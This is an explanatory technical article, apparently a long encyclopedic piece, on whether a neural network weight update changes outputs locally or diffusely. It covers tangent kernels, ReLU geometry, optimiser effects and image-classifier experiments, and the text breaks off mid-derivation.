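# Local and diffuse learning in neural networks: how far the effect of a weight update spreads

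## What does it mean for learning to be local or diffuse?

A neural network learns through small adjustments to its weights, which are a large set of numbers. Different inputs share these weights, so an adjustment that improves the answer to one question may also change the answers to others. Learning is local when such adjustments change the network's behaviour mainly on a small cluster of inputs similar to the training example, and diffuse when they change it on many inputs unlike the example. The contrast in this form comes from *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. Vaintrob's local example is the part of a language model that completes "Barack" with "Obama", and his diffuse example is "understanding logic". Which is more common matters to anyone who wants to correct one mistake in a model without introducing others.

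### How training works

A network is a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the set of weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A deep learning lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the loss over all the training data the "empirical risk".

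The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training takes a step in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and each such change to the weights is a weight update. In practice the gradient is usually an average over a batch of examples, and the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into steps) may rescale it or mix in earlier gradients.

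A linear model with two weights shows how a training step on one input can change the output on another. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, start both weights at zero, and train on the input (1, 0) with a target of 1. Only $w_1$ changes, because $w_2$ multiplies a zero. If the step raises $w_1$ to 0.5, the output on (1, 0) rises to 0.5. The output on (1, 1) also rises to 0.5, though the model wasn't trained on that input, and the output on (0, 1) stays at 0.

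Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing the error back from the output through every layer. Researchers also use "local learning" in a different sense, to mean training rules that avoid end-to-end backpropagation and give each module of a network its own learning signal. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models of up to two billion weights.

A network memorises when it fits particular training examples in a way that does not help on others, and generalises when it behaves correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. A network can do both. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes work from about a decade ago in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks that generalise well can also memorise entirely random labels. It also describes "benign overfitting", in which a network fits an odd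 example but distorts its function only near that example, and uses the common structure everywhere else.

Local learning can generalise, and memorising a single example can have diffuse effects. An update that improves a classifier on one breed of dog is local, but it also generalises if it helps on new photographs of that breed. Bending a high-degree polynomial to pass through one stray point can shift the curve far from that point without making it more accurate there.

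### Vaintrob's proposal

Vaintrob was not mainly writing about the spread of updates. His post, *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, takes up a puzzle: neural networks are not linear, yet linear regression (fitting a straight line or flat plane to data) reproduces several of their large-scale behaviours surprisingly well. One of these is double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. He called his explanation a "hot take" and said he was not confident that it was correct. It rests on four assumptions:

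1. A network's internal workings split into many low-level features, each in its own low-dimensional linear subspace, and later processing handles these features separately or in small groups. This is weaker than the common assumption that every feature is a single direction.
2. Inside such a subspace the data are fairly smooth, so that a small enough patch looks flat in most directions.
3. The correct answer is roughly a linear function of the features over a small region, even where the labels themselves are discrete.
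4. A weight change has an at least partly local effect, which only a small number of datapoints feel to a significant degree. Vaintrob drew this from a picture of the network as a maximum of many linear functions.

If all four conditions hold, a typical update concerns one cluster of inputs, the cluster is nearly flat, and the target is nearly linear over it. Learning on that cluster then amounts to linear regression in a few dimensions.

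Vaintrob said he believed the four assumptions much more strongly than the conclusion, but he hedged the one about locality. He thought that both forms of learning most likely occur and that the difference is "more like a spectrum than a dichotomy". His post raises a good question about locality but provides little evidence. It reports no measurements, and its only prediction is that a network should look like a collection of different linear regressions at several levels of granularity.

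Vaintrob argued that "locality" means nothing without the assumption of low-dimensional features, because scattered points in a high-dimensional space are all very far from one another. For example, if 28-by-28 images are made of random pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the typical distance between two of them is 11.4, and about 95% of pairs fall within half a unit of that figure. No image has a near neighbour, so there is no cluster for an update to affect. Real photographs are much less random, which is why low-dimensional features are plausible. Vaintrob added that a weaker condition would be enough, namely that inputs form clusters under some low-dimensional mapping, linear or not, at some layer.

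His later posts define the "memorisation–generalisation spectrum" in terms of circuits, the component computations that together produce a network's answer. *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* ranks circuits by efficiency, meaning how much a circuit reduces error for its complexity, and places memorising circuits at the inefficient end. *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* applies this to addition modulo a prime $p$, which has $p^2$ possible questions. A memorising circuit supplies the answer to one question, while a generalising circuit improves the answers to all of them. The ranking applies to finished circuits, each of which may be the product of thousands of updates, so it does not show how far any single update spreads.

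### The reach of an update

To measure the spread, compare the network's outputs before and after one update. The reach of the update is the set of inputs on which the output noticeably changes, together with the size of the change. Van Deventer and Bosman (2024), in *Distal Interference*, give a version of this in symbols. For a step on a training input $v$, they define the total change over the domain $D$ of possible inputs, and the part of it that falls on distant inputs:

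$$\int_{D} |f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)|\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_{d(x,v)>\delta} |f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)|\,dx$$

The part of an update's effect that falls on distant inputs is called "distal interference". If it is a small share of the total effect, the update is local. Calculating that share requires a distance $d$ and a cut-off $\delta$, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right choice of either. The total also doesn't show how the effect is spread, since changing the output by 1 on a single input gives the same total as changing it by 0.001 on each of a thousand inputs. A useful measurement therefore reports both how many inputs are affected and by how much.

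*An analytical framework for local feedforward networks* (Weaver, Baird and Polycarpou, 1998) studies interference, in which learning in one area of the input space causes unlearning in another, and calls networks with less interference "spatially local". Its measures depend on the learning algorithm as well as the weights and architecture, so locality is a property of a network and its training rule together. The paper also proves that, with enough weights, even simple one-hidden-layer networks can be arbitrarily local and still approximate any continuous function, though this does not show that ordinary training finds such networks.

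### Few inputs or few weights

An update can alter a small share of a network's weights and still have diffuse effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, to within a small tolerance. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% the same. Yet reinforcement learning changes behaviour on a wide range of inputs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to produce long chains of reasoning this way, while 86% of its weights stayed the same through more than 8,000 steps.

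Changing a few weights can damage a language model's text prediction in general. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a handful of individual weights in OLMo-1B to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. The effect is not universal, since zeroing weights chosen for their large size had no measurable effect in five other models. Zeroing a weight is also a much more drastic change than a training step.

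Whether an update changes few weights depends on whether one counts the trained parameters or the weights they modify. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers on top of a language model with 7.6 billion weights and raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1. Fixed matrices converted those 13 numbers into changes to weight matrices throughout the model, so a great many underlying weights changed.

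Conversely, an update can change every weight but leave the output on some input unchanged, because the small effects on that output cancel out. Van Deventer and Bosman point out that such cancellation is more fragile than a true lack of shared weights, since rounding or the optimiser's adjustments can disrupt it.

### One step or a whole run

Reach, as defined above, describes a single update, but a training run contains thousands or millions of updates. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) therefore starts with how one training example influences one other example in a single step, and then moves to influence that accumulates over time.

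The combined effect of many steps can be more or less local than the effect of each one. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps, each on a different example, moves the output on its own example by 1 and on every other example by 0.01, always in the same direction. Each step looks local, because its effect is 100 times larger on its own example than on any other. But if the effects simply add, the output on every example moves by about 11 in total, and about 10 of that comes from steps on other examples. Wide effects can also cancel out. For example, a step on a photograph of a cat may raise the "cat" score on every image, and a later step on a dog may lower it again.

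The effect of one update also may not fade quickly. In an experiment in *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026), one of two copies of a model took a step on a chosen batch at step 5,000, and both copies then trained on the same sequence of batches. The effect of that update could still be measured thousands of steps later.

### Change in output or change in loss

Some researchers measure how far an update spreads by the change in the network's output and others by the change in its loss, and the same update can look diffuse by the first measure and local by the second. Consider a classifier with two classes that turns a score $z$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the correct class. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to the score on two images. The loss falls by 0.219 on an image where the network was undecided ($z=0$), but by only 0.00097, about 225 times less, on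 an image where it was already confident ($z=6$). A study that tracked only the loss would probably record no effect on the second image.

The loss also depends on the label. If an update raises the "cat" score on every input, the loss falls on cats and rises on dogs, so the average loss may hardly change even though every output did. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, preferred outputs for a related reason: when labels contain errors, the loss gradients late in training mostly reflect the leftover noise and point in random directions. The loss is still the better guide for judging whether an update did harm.

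### Similar by which measure?

Local learning changes behaviour on similar inputs, so whether an update counts as local depends largely on how we measure similarity. One option is a measure that doesn't depend on the network, such as the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. Charpiat and colleagues note that this distance can increase sharply when an image shifts or rotates by an amount that people barely notice.

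Perfect locality in pixel distance is also infeasible. A lookup table achieves it by dividing the input space into cells and storing a separate value for each, but even if each pixel's range is split only in two, a 28-by-28 image needs $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. Van Deventer and Bosman proved that the number of weights must grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions in any model that can learn at every input and whose updates have exactly zero first-order effect beyond a fixed distance in the raw input. The proof does not rule out small effects beyond that distance, so approximate locality remains possible.

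The alternative is to ask the network. Charpiat and colleagues were trying to explain how a network trained on badly aligned building maps had produced alignments far better than its own training labels. Their explanation was that errors average out over inputs that the network treats as similar, so they needed a definition of "similar" from the network's side. They chose this one: if a small step changes the output on $x$ by $\varepsilon$, the output on $x'$ changes by about $\varepsilon k$, where

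$$k(x,x') = \frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2}$$

and the inputs are similar to the extent that $k$ is large. In the toy network above, $k$ is 1 from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Defining "similar" as "affected by the same update" suits their purpose well, but that definition would make a test of locality meaningless, because updates would affect only similar inputs by definition. Even if a step on any image shifted the network's output on every other image equally, the network would pass the test, since all images would count as similar.

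Comparing the network's internal activations on two inputs avoids only some of the circularity. Charpiat and colleagues show that, in networks without shared weights, the numerator of $k$ is a weighted sum of products of activations. Some agreement between similar activations and shared effects is therefore built in.

Vaintrob's version is about the network's own features, so a fair test has to find the clusters before taking the training step, using a method that doesn't rely on updates. For diffuse learning, the natural choice is an outside measure of similarity, such as whether two texts share a subject or any wording. The number of inputs a step affects avoids the circularity altogether, because no definition of similarity fixes that number in advance.

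## Why would a step on one input leave most others unchanged?

A training step on one input can leave the output on another almost unchanged either because the network already fits the training example well, so the whole step is small, or because the two outputs depend on the weights in nearly unrelated ways. A short formula separates these two reasons.

### The effect of one small step

Suppose a network with a single output $f(x)$ takes a step on the input $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, times the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The weights therefore change by

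$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

The output on another input $x'$ has its own gradient, $\nabla_\theta f(x')$, which lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. For a small step, multiplying each weight's change by this sensitivity and adding up the results gives the change at $x'$:

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

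The product $K$ is the tangent kernel. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) derives the same formula to study how a step on one image affects the prediction on another.

In the two-weight linear model from the previous section, the gradient of the output is the input, so the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative at the start is −1, and a learning rate of 0.5 gives the rise of 0.5 found earlier. The formula is exact here because the output is linear in the weights.

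The learning rate and the loss derivative scale the change on every input equally. The derivative depends only on the training example and measures how far the output still has to move. For a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss, Ren writes it as the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the rest). With two classes and a score $z$ for the correct one, the derivative is −0.5 when the network is undecided ($z=0$) and about −0.0025 when it is confident and right ($z=6$). The step in the confident case is about 200 times smaller if the kernel is the same. A model that already predicts most of its training data well will therefore take mostly small steps, and the few examples it fits badly will account for much of the change. If the loss is instead the squared error of the probabilities, a confidently wrong example also produces a small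 step, because the derivative contains an extra factor that approaches 0 as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

A small step is not the same as a local one. When a network fits $x$ well, a step on $x$ barely changes the output on any input, including $x$ itself. Dividing by the change at $x$ removes both the learning rate and the loss derivative:

$$\frac{\Delta f(x')}{\Delta f(x)} \approx \frac{K(x,x')}{K(x,x)}$$

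This relative change is the similarity that Charpiat and colleagues defined. It is the right quantity for comparing how local two updates are, but the absolute change matters more for judging whether an update did damage.

The kernel is the only factor that involves $x'$. Each weight adds to the kernel the product of the two outputs' sensitivities to that weight, so the kernel is large when the weights that matter for $x$ also matter for $x'$, in the same direction. When they mostly matter in opposite directions, the kernel is negative, and a step that raises one output lowers the other.

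A classifier with many classes has one score per class, so the kernel becomes a table that relates each score on $x$ to each score on $x'$. In Ren's experiment with handwritten digits, a single step on a "4" raised the probability of "4" on an image of a "9", but not the probability of "9", and changed almost nothing on an image of a "0". Ren's version of the formula also corrects for the requirement that probabilities add up to one. An update that raises every score on an image by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an update can be diffuse in the scores without affecting the classifier's answers.

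The formula ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, but these are often modest. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) values each training example by adding up its estimated effects on the loss over the steps of a run. Its first-order estimate of a step's effect was generally within 10% of the true effect, and a second-order estimate was within 4%.

### A maximum of straight lines

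Vaintrob had a geometric reason to expect most of these effects to be small. He pictured a network as the maximum of many linear functions, in which each update moves one of them. Take

$$f(x) = \max(-x,\; 0,\; x-1)$$

which falls until $x=0$, stays flat until $x=1$ and then rises. Consider ten inputs spaced 0.5 apart, from −2 to 2.5. If an update raises the middle line from 0 to 0.1, the output changes only at 0, 0.5 and 1. At the other seven inputs one of the outer lines is still higher, so the middle line doesn't matter there. If the whole function were a single straight line, raising it by 0.1 would change all ten outputs.

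A gradient step usually tilts a line as well as raising it, which widens the difference between a single line and the three-line function. For a single line $wx+b$, the kernel is $xx'+1$. A step at $x=0.5$ that raises the output there by 0.1 raises it by 0.18 at $x=2.5$, so the output changes more at the distant input than at the training input. Statisticians call this leverage. The same step on the middle line of the three-line function still changes only three outputs.

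How local the update is depends on the number of lines. Raising the left line by 0.1 changes five of the ten outputs, and raising the right line changes four. For an update to affect only Vaintrob's "small number of datapoints", a function needs many pieces, each the highest on only a small share of the data.

A ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, outputs the larger of its input and zero. It is therefore a maximum of two linear functions, and a network of ReLUs combines many such maxima in layers. During training, the gradient passes back only through the piece that is active for the current input, so the parameters of the other pieces get no update. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) analyse networks in these terms in *From Hard to Soft*, and Vaintrob discusses their work in a later post, *On polytopes*.

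Many networks use smooth activation functions, in which no piece switches off completely. Balestriero and Baraniuk obtain several of these by replacing the hard choice of the highest line with a weighted average that gives higher lines more weight. Suppose the weights in the three-line example are proportional to $e^{5\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the height of a line. Raising the middle line by 0.1 then changes all ten outputs. The output rises by 0.116 at input 0.5 and by 0.063 at 0 and 1. It falls by about 0.010 at −0.5 and 1.5, and moves by less than 0.004 at the other five inputs. The update is still local if such small changes do not count as noticeable.

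There is a more serious problem with the picture, which is that it gives each line its own weights. Networks don't generally work like that. The same three-piece function can be written as a small ReLU network:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + b, \qquad b = 0$$

At $x=0.5$ both neurons are inactive, so a training step there can change only the constant $b$, which moves all ten outputs by the same amount. The function is the same as the earlier one, but the update is now completely diffuse instead of local. Knowing that a network is made up of linear pieces is therefore not enough to show that its updates are local, because that also depends on which pieces share weights.

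### How local is a random ReLU network?

He and Su work out the amount of sharing for a simple network with one layer of ReLU neurons, whose outputs the network adds or subtracts. Only the weights going into the neurons are trained. A step on $x$ adds a multiple of $x$ to the weights of every neuron that is active on $x$ and leaves the other neurons alone. The change affects the output on $x'$ only through neurons that are also active on $x'$. Leaving out the bias terms (constants that the network adds to each neuron's input), the relative change is approximately

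$$\frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|^2}\times\frac{\text{number of neurons active on both } x \text{ and } x'}{\text{number of neurons active on } x}$$

A linear model has only the first factor, which is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two inputs if they have the same length. The second factor comes from the ReLU.

For random weights, simple geometry gives the second factor. Each neuron is active on one side of a plane through the origin, pointing in a random direction. Such a plane separates $x$ from $x'$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so a neuron that is active on $x$ is also active on $x'$ with probability $1-\theta/\pi$. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) uses the same expression, which goes back to Cho and Saul, as a building block of the tangent kernel. The relative change is therefore

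$$\cos\theta\,\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)$$

The table gives its value for a fairly similar pair of inputs, a weakly similar pair, and a pair that point in broadly opposite directions. The last row uses the same setup, except that each neuron fires only when its weighted input is more than two standard deviations above zero, which happens on about 2.3% of inputs.

| Model | Cosine 0.7 | Cosine 0.2 | Cosine −0.5 |
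|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Random ReLU network | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| Random ReLU network, sparse firing | 0.23 | 0.012 | almost 0 |

The random ReLU network is only slightly more local than the linear model. A step affects the fairly similar input 3.5 times as much as the weakly similar one in the linear model, and 4.6 times as much in the ReLU network. Two inputs at an angle of 90 degrees or less share at least half of their active neurons, so the ReLU can at most halve the effect that a linear model would have. Any two images with no negative pixel values are within 90 degrees of each other.

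Sparse firing makes far more difference, raising the ratio between the two effects to about 19 even with random, untrained weights. When firing is sparse, two unrelated inputs share few active neurons, as the max-of-lines picture assumes.

### What learned features add

Training can also make a network more local by changing which inputs look alike to its later layers. In a fully connected layer deep inside a network, the contribution to the kernel is a product of two similarities:

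$$\big(h(x)\cdot h(x')\big)\,\big(g(x)\cdot g(x')\big)$$

Here $h$ is the set of activations entering the layer, and $g$ is the sensitivity of the final output to the input of each neuron in that layer. If training gives cats and lorries nearly orthogonal activations, the first similarity is close to zero, and a step on a cat hardly affects lorries through that layer, even if their pixels are similar. The step also has little effect on lorries through that layer if the outputs for cats and lorries depend on different neurons further along.

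*Neurashed* (Su, 2021) offers a simplified model of this process, in which a network is a hierarchy of features, such as "cat head" and "cat tail" below "cat". Each input makes some of the features fire, and a training step strengthens every feature that fired. Inputs from different classes tend to share low-level features but differ in high-level ones. A step on a leopard image therefore strengthens many of the features the network uses for tigers, but far fewer of those it uses for brown bears.

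Su's model only partly explains locality. It shows that updates will be local if similar inputs fire similar features, but its hierarchy of features is fixed from the start, so it doesn't explain why training would produce such features. The model also gives a reason to expect some diffuse learning. Features that many classes share fire more often, so they grow faster, and strengthening them affects every class that uses them.

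In He and Su's image experiments, similarities computed from trained weights separated classes better than similarities computed from random weights, which fits the view that learned features matter. But learning features does not always make a network more local. A network that learns modular addition may come to use the same features for every question, so a step that improves those features improves all the answers.

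Random ReLU weights alone therefore can't produce the strong locality that Vaintrob described. If a real network has it, the likely causes are sparse activation and learned features that separate dissimilar inputs. Both can vary between layers, so an update's effect may be local through some layers and diffuse through others.

### What spreads an update

The calculation above left out several parts of ordinary training, and most of them make updates more diffuse.

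**Output layers and biases.** Training the output weights as well adds the term $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ to the kernel. ReLU activations are never negative, so neither is this term, and it is positive whenever any neuron is active on both inputs. With this term included, the formula in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) gives relative changes of about 0.64, 0.27 and −0.03 at the three cosines. Biases increase the sharing further because they apply to every input. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) gives a formula with an adjustable bias strength. With that strength set to 1 and inputs of length 1, the relative changes are about 0.75, 0.53 and 0.32. Such a network is more diffuse than a linear model without biases, and a step on one input pushes the output in the same direction even on a broadly opposite input. The figures depend on the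 strength of the biases relative to the inputs.

These results also suggest that having many weights does not by itself make updates local. Gradients on different inputs pass through the same neurons and have a good deal in common. In the bias-free network with both layers trained, a step on one input has a relative effect of about 0.16 on a perpendicular input, and widening the network does not reduce this to zero. If gradients were random directions, a step on one input would barely affect any other, because two random directions in a space of a million dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.001.

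When a step is large, the first-order formula can miss pieces that the step switches on, because it uses the gradient from before the step. In the three-line example, raising the middle line by 0.1 changes three outputs, but raising it by 0.6 changes five and by 1.1 changes seven, because the line overtakes its neighbours. He and Su's formula relies on the step being small enough to switch only a tiny fraction of neurons on or off.

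**Momentum.** Many optimisers move the weights along a running average of recent gradients. With a common setting, the newest gradient counts for only a tenth of this average. A step taken on a photograph of a cat therefore includes large contributions from earlier batches, and may change the outputs on inputs unrelated to cats. The photograph itself does not necessarily affect more inputs than it would without momentum. About half of its effect arrives within seven steps and the rest later, but it falls on roughly the same inputs. An experiment that compares outputs before and after one step has to separate the photograph's effect from that of earlier batches, for instance by running the step with and without the photograph.

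**Rescaled gradients.** Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, approximate the early stage of training with Adam by a rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For a batch of one example, the formula becomes

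$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\right)\;\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta f(x)\big)$$

The size of the step no longer depends on the size of the loss derivative, so a well-fitted example produces as large a step as a badly fitted one. The 200-fold difference between the undecided and the confident classifier disappears. The effect is weaker in a larger batch, because the optimiser combines the gradients before rescaling them and the badly fitted examples can still dominate the total.

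Taking the sign of each gradient component can also turn a local update into a diffuse one. Suppose a network has two weights, and its output has gradient (1, 0.01) on $x$ and (0, 1) on $x'$. Under plain gradient descent, a step on $x$ changes the output on $x'$ by about 1% as much as the output on $x$. The sign rule replaces the first gradient with (1, 1), so the second weight moves as far as the first even though it hardly affects the output on $x$, and the relative effect on $x'$ rises to 99%.

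A gradient entry that is exactly zero stays zero under this rule, so neurons that were inactive on $x$ still receive no update from it. Locality is therefore more likely to survive the rescaling when it comes from inactive neurons than when it comes from many small gradient entries.

The sign rule is only an approximation for early training. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when the batch is large, for instance late in training. Even so, *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) estimates the effect of a single step by multiplying the test example's gradient by the training example's actual update direction. The version for plain gradient descent would use the training example's gradient instead.

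Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, whatever the example. Similarly, in Su's model, every feature that does not fire becomes a little weaker. Because weight decay changes the whole network, no step that uses it is perfectly local.

### Does local learning amount to many small regressions?

To explain why linear regression imitates neural networks so well, Vaintrob treats learning on each cluster of inputs as a separate small regression. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su had earlier compared neural networks more loosely to local methods, such as nearest neighbours and local polynomial regression, which fit each point using only nearby data. They suggested that, unlike in these methods, the data determine the size of a network's neighbourhoods, but they left a formal account to future work.

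The tangent kernel makes Vaintrob's version more precise. Suppose the position of an input within its cluster is given by a few coordinates $z$. A linear regression on these coordinates, with a constant term, has the kernel $1+z\cdot z'$. Learning will consist of separate small regressions if two conditions hold:

- The kernel is close to zero for inputs in different clusters.
- Within a cluster it has roughly the form $1+z\cdot z'$, up to a choice of scale for each term.

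Locality gives only the first condition. A lookup table is perfectly local, but it learns only a constant for each cell, not a slope. The second condition has to come from Vaintrob's other assumptions, which are that the features have few dimensions and that the data and the answers are smooth.

The first condition is also strict, because small effects between clusters can add up. In the random ReLU network, a step on an input at cosine 0.2 has a relative effect of 0.11, so nine such steps in the same direction move the output about as much as one step on the input itself. When both layers are trained, it takes only four. With thousands of clusters, the regressions can be treated as separate only if the effects between clusters are far smaller than this or cancel out.

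Learning can also change which inputs belong to which regression. When the middle line in the earlier example rose by 0.1, its borders moved from 0 and 1 to −0.1 and 1.1. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that, for a particular choice of biases, a layer assigns inputs to pieces exactly as K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, assigns points to their nearest centres. A network that learns this way therefore solves a clustering problem and a set of regressions together. The clustering part is not linear, so linear regression can't model it.

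The linear pieces of a ReLU network are also too small to fit a separate regression in each one. Vaintrob points out in *On polytopes* that even a single layer that applies a ReLU to each of $d$ inputs divides the input space into $2^d$ regions. For $d=50$ that is about $10^{15}$, far more than the number of examples in most datasets, so a typical region would contain one example or none. Vaintrob calls the exact shapes of these regions "a geometric form of noise" and recommends studying averages over many of them, which track how curved the function is.

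A usable cluster would therefore have to span many regions over which the network's function is roughly flat. This is plausible, because neighbouring regions usually differ in only a few active neurons. *Mad Max* (2018) develops a measure of distance between images based on which pieces each activates, and a measure like this could help find such clusters.

The main weakness of Vaintrob's explanation is that linear regression can model a network well even when the effects of its updates aren't local. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) gives a different reason why linear regression works. In a very wide network with suitable random starting weights, each weight moves so little that the output gradients stay almost fixed throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear regression with those gradients as its features. This holds however diffuse the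 kernel is. The network with biases described above, in which a step on one input noticeably changes the output even on broadly opposite inputs, becomes such a regression when it is wide enough.

Something similar can happen in real language models. Malladi and colleagues studied fine-tuning on 14 language tasks and found that a fixed kernel often described training well if a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. But in Ren's experiments with handwritten digits, the size of the kernel changed a lot during training, although the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. A changing kernel means that the network is learning new features, which regression with a fixed kernel leaves out.

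Reproducing double descent or some other large-scale behaviour with linear regression is not evidence that updates are local, because one global regression would reproduce it too. An experiment could distinguish separate local regressions from a single shared one by keeping the number of training examples in one cluster fixed while adding examples from other clusters. The network's error on the first cluster should stay about the same if the regressions are separate, but it could rise or fall if all the clusters share one.

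## How far does one update reach in an image classifier?

In image classifiers, a training step on one picture usually changes the network's output most on pictures that belong to the same class or look similar. Researchers have found this pattern repeatedly since 2019, mostly in small networks. Vaintrob's argument depends on a step affecting only a handful of pictures, which these experiments do not show.

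### Measuring the change in output

He and Su measure the relative change from the previous section, without its sign, by taking an actual training step on $x$ and comparing the outputs on $x$ and $x'$ before and after:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x,x') = \frac{|f_{t+1}(x')-f_t(x')|}{|f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)|}$$

A ratio of 1 means that both outputs moved equally far. A network is locally elastic if the ratio falls gradually as $x'$ becomes less similar to $x$.

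They first trained networks to separate two intertwined loops in three-dimensional space, and then two nested box-shaped surfaces. In ReLU networks, the correlation between relative change and distance (measured along the loop or surface) was −0.97 for the loops and −0.92 for the boxes, compared with −0.48 and −0.14 in linear networks of the same size. A network with a smooth activation function reached −0.99 on the loops, so the pattern does not require neurons that switch off completely.

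The effect shrinks with distance, but these correlations don't measure by how much. On the loops, the average relative change was 0.44 in the ReLU network and 0.68 in the linear one. A step in the ReLU network therefore moved the output on other points almost half as far, on average, as on the training point. Simple geometry gives similar values. In a linear model without a constant term, a step on one point of a circle pushes the output on the opposite point equally far the other way, and the average relative change around the circle is $2/\pi$, or 0.64. The earlier formula for a random ReLU network gives 0.32. The trained ReLU network was therefore more local than a linear model, but not noticeably more local than a ReLU network with random weights.

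For real images, He and Su used an indirect test. If a step on a handwritten 5 mostly affects other 5s, the effects of steps alone should be enough to sort 5s from 8s. They mixed 500 images of 5s with 500 of 8s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave them all the same label. They then trained a network to distinguish this mixture from 1,000 images of other digits, and recorded how each step on an image in the mixture changed the output on the others. A clustering algorithm used these records to split the mixture in two.

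The table gives scores for six pairs of digits that are hard to tell apart by their pixels. Guessing would score 50%. The networks were trained with squared error, and the scores use a variant of the measure that divides by the loss derivative and so estimates the tangent kernel.

| Basis for sorting | Average accuracy | Range over six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels alone | 60.4% | 50.4–76.5% |
| Steps in a linear network | 60.5% | 50.1–76.1% |
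| Steps in a ReLU network with random starting weights | 60.4% | 50.4–75.9% |
| Steps in a ReLU network after training | 69.6% | 63.8–78.8% |
| Steps in a convolutional network after training | 80.9% | 64.1–97.6% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. A network with random weights did no better than raw pixels, which is consistent with the role of learned features described earlier.

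The result depends heavily on the choice of digits and loss function, though. For 5s and 8s, the trained ReLU network scored 71.0% when the other digits were 3s and 9s, but only 50.2–54.4% with five other choices. With the usual logarithmic loss, its average over the six pairs fell to 56.4%, below the score for pixels alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best variant averaged 55.5%, against about 51% for pixels. The test is therefore reasonable evidence of locality for digits but weak evidence for photographs.

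He and Su also tested a much larger network, ResNet-152, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They took single steps on 50 pictures of tabby cats and measured the effects on 25 pictures of tiger cats and 25 of warplanes. A rank test found significantly larger changes on the tiger cats (p = 0.0007), but the average relative change was larger for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). Both averages are above 1, meaning that the steps changed the network's output on other pictures more than on the training picture. This may be because the network was already so confident about some tabby cats that its output on them barely moved. Dividing by such a small change can inflate an average, but it has much less effect on a rank test.

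In one example, one update on a picture of a tabby cat changed the classifier's prediction for a picture of a tiger cat 15 times as much as its prediction for a picture of a warplane, although the warplane picture was closer to the tabby picture in pixel distance.

### Does the step help or harm other images?

A large change in output can be an improvement or a mistake. Earlier in 2019, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, had asked whether a step that lowers the loss on one image also lowers it on another. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the loss gradients on the two images. A step of size $\varepsilon$ against $g_1$ changes the two losses by

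$$\Delta L_1 = -\varepsilon\, g_1\cdot g_1 + O(\varepsilon^2), \qquad \Delta L_2 = -\varepsilon\, g_1\cdot g_2 + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

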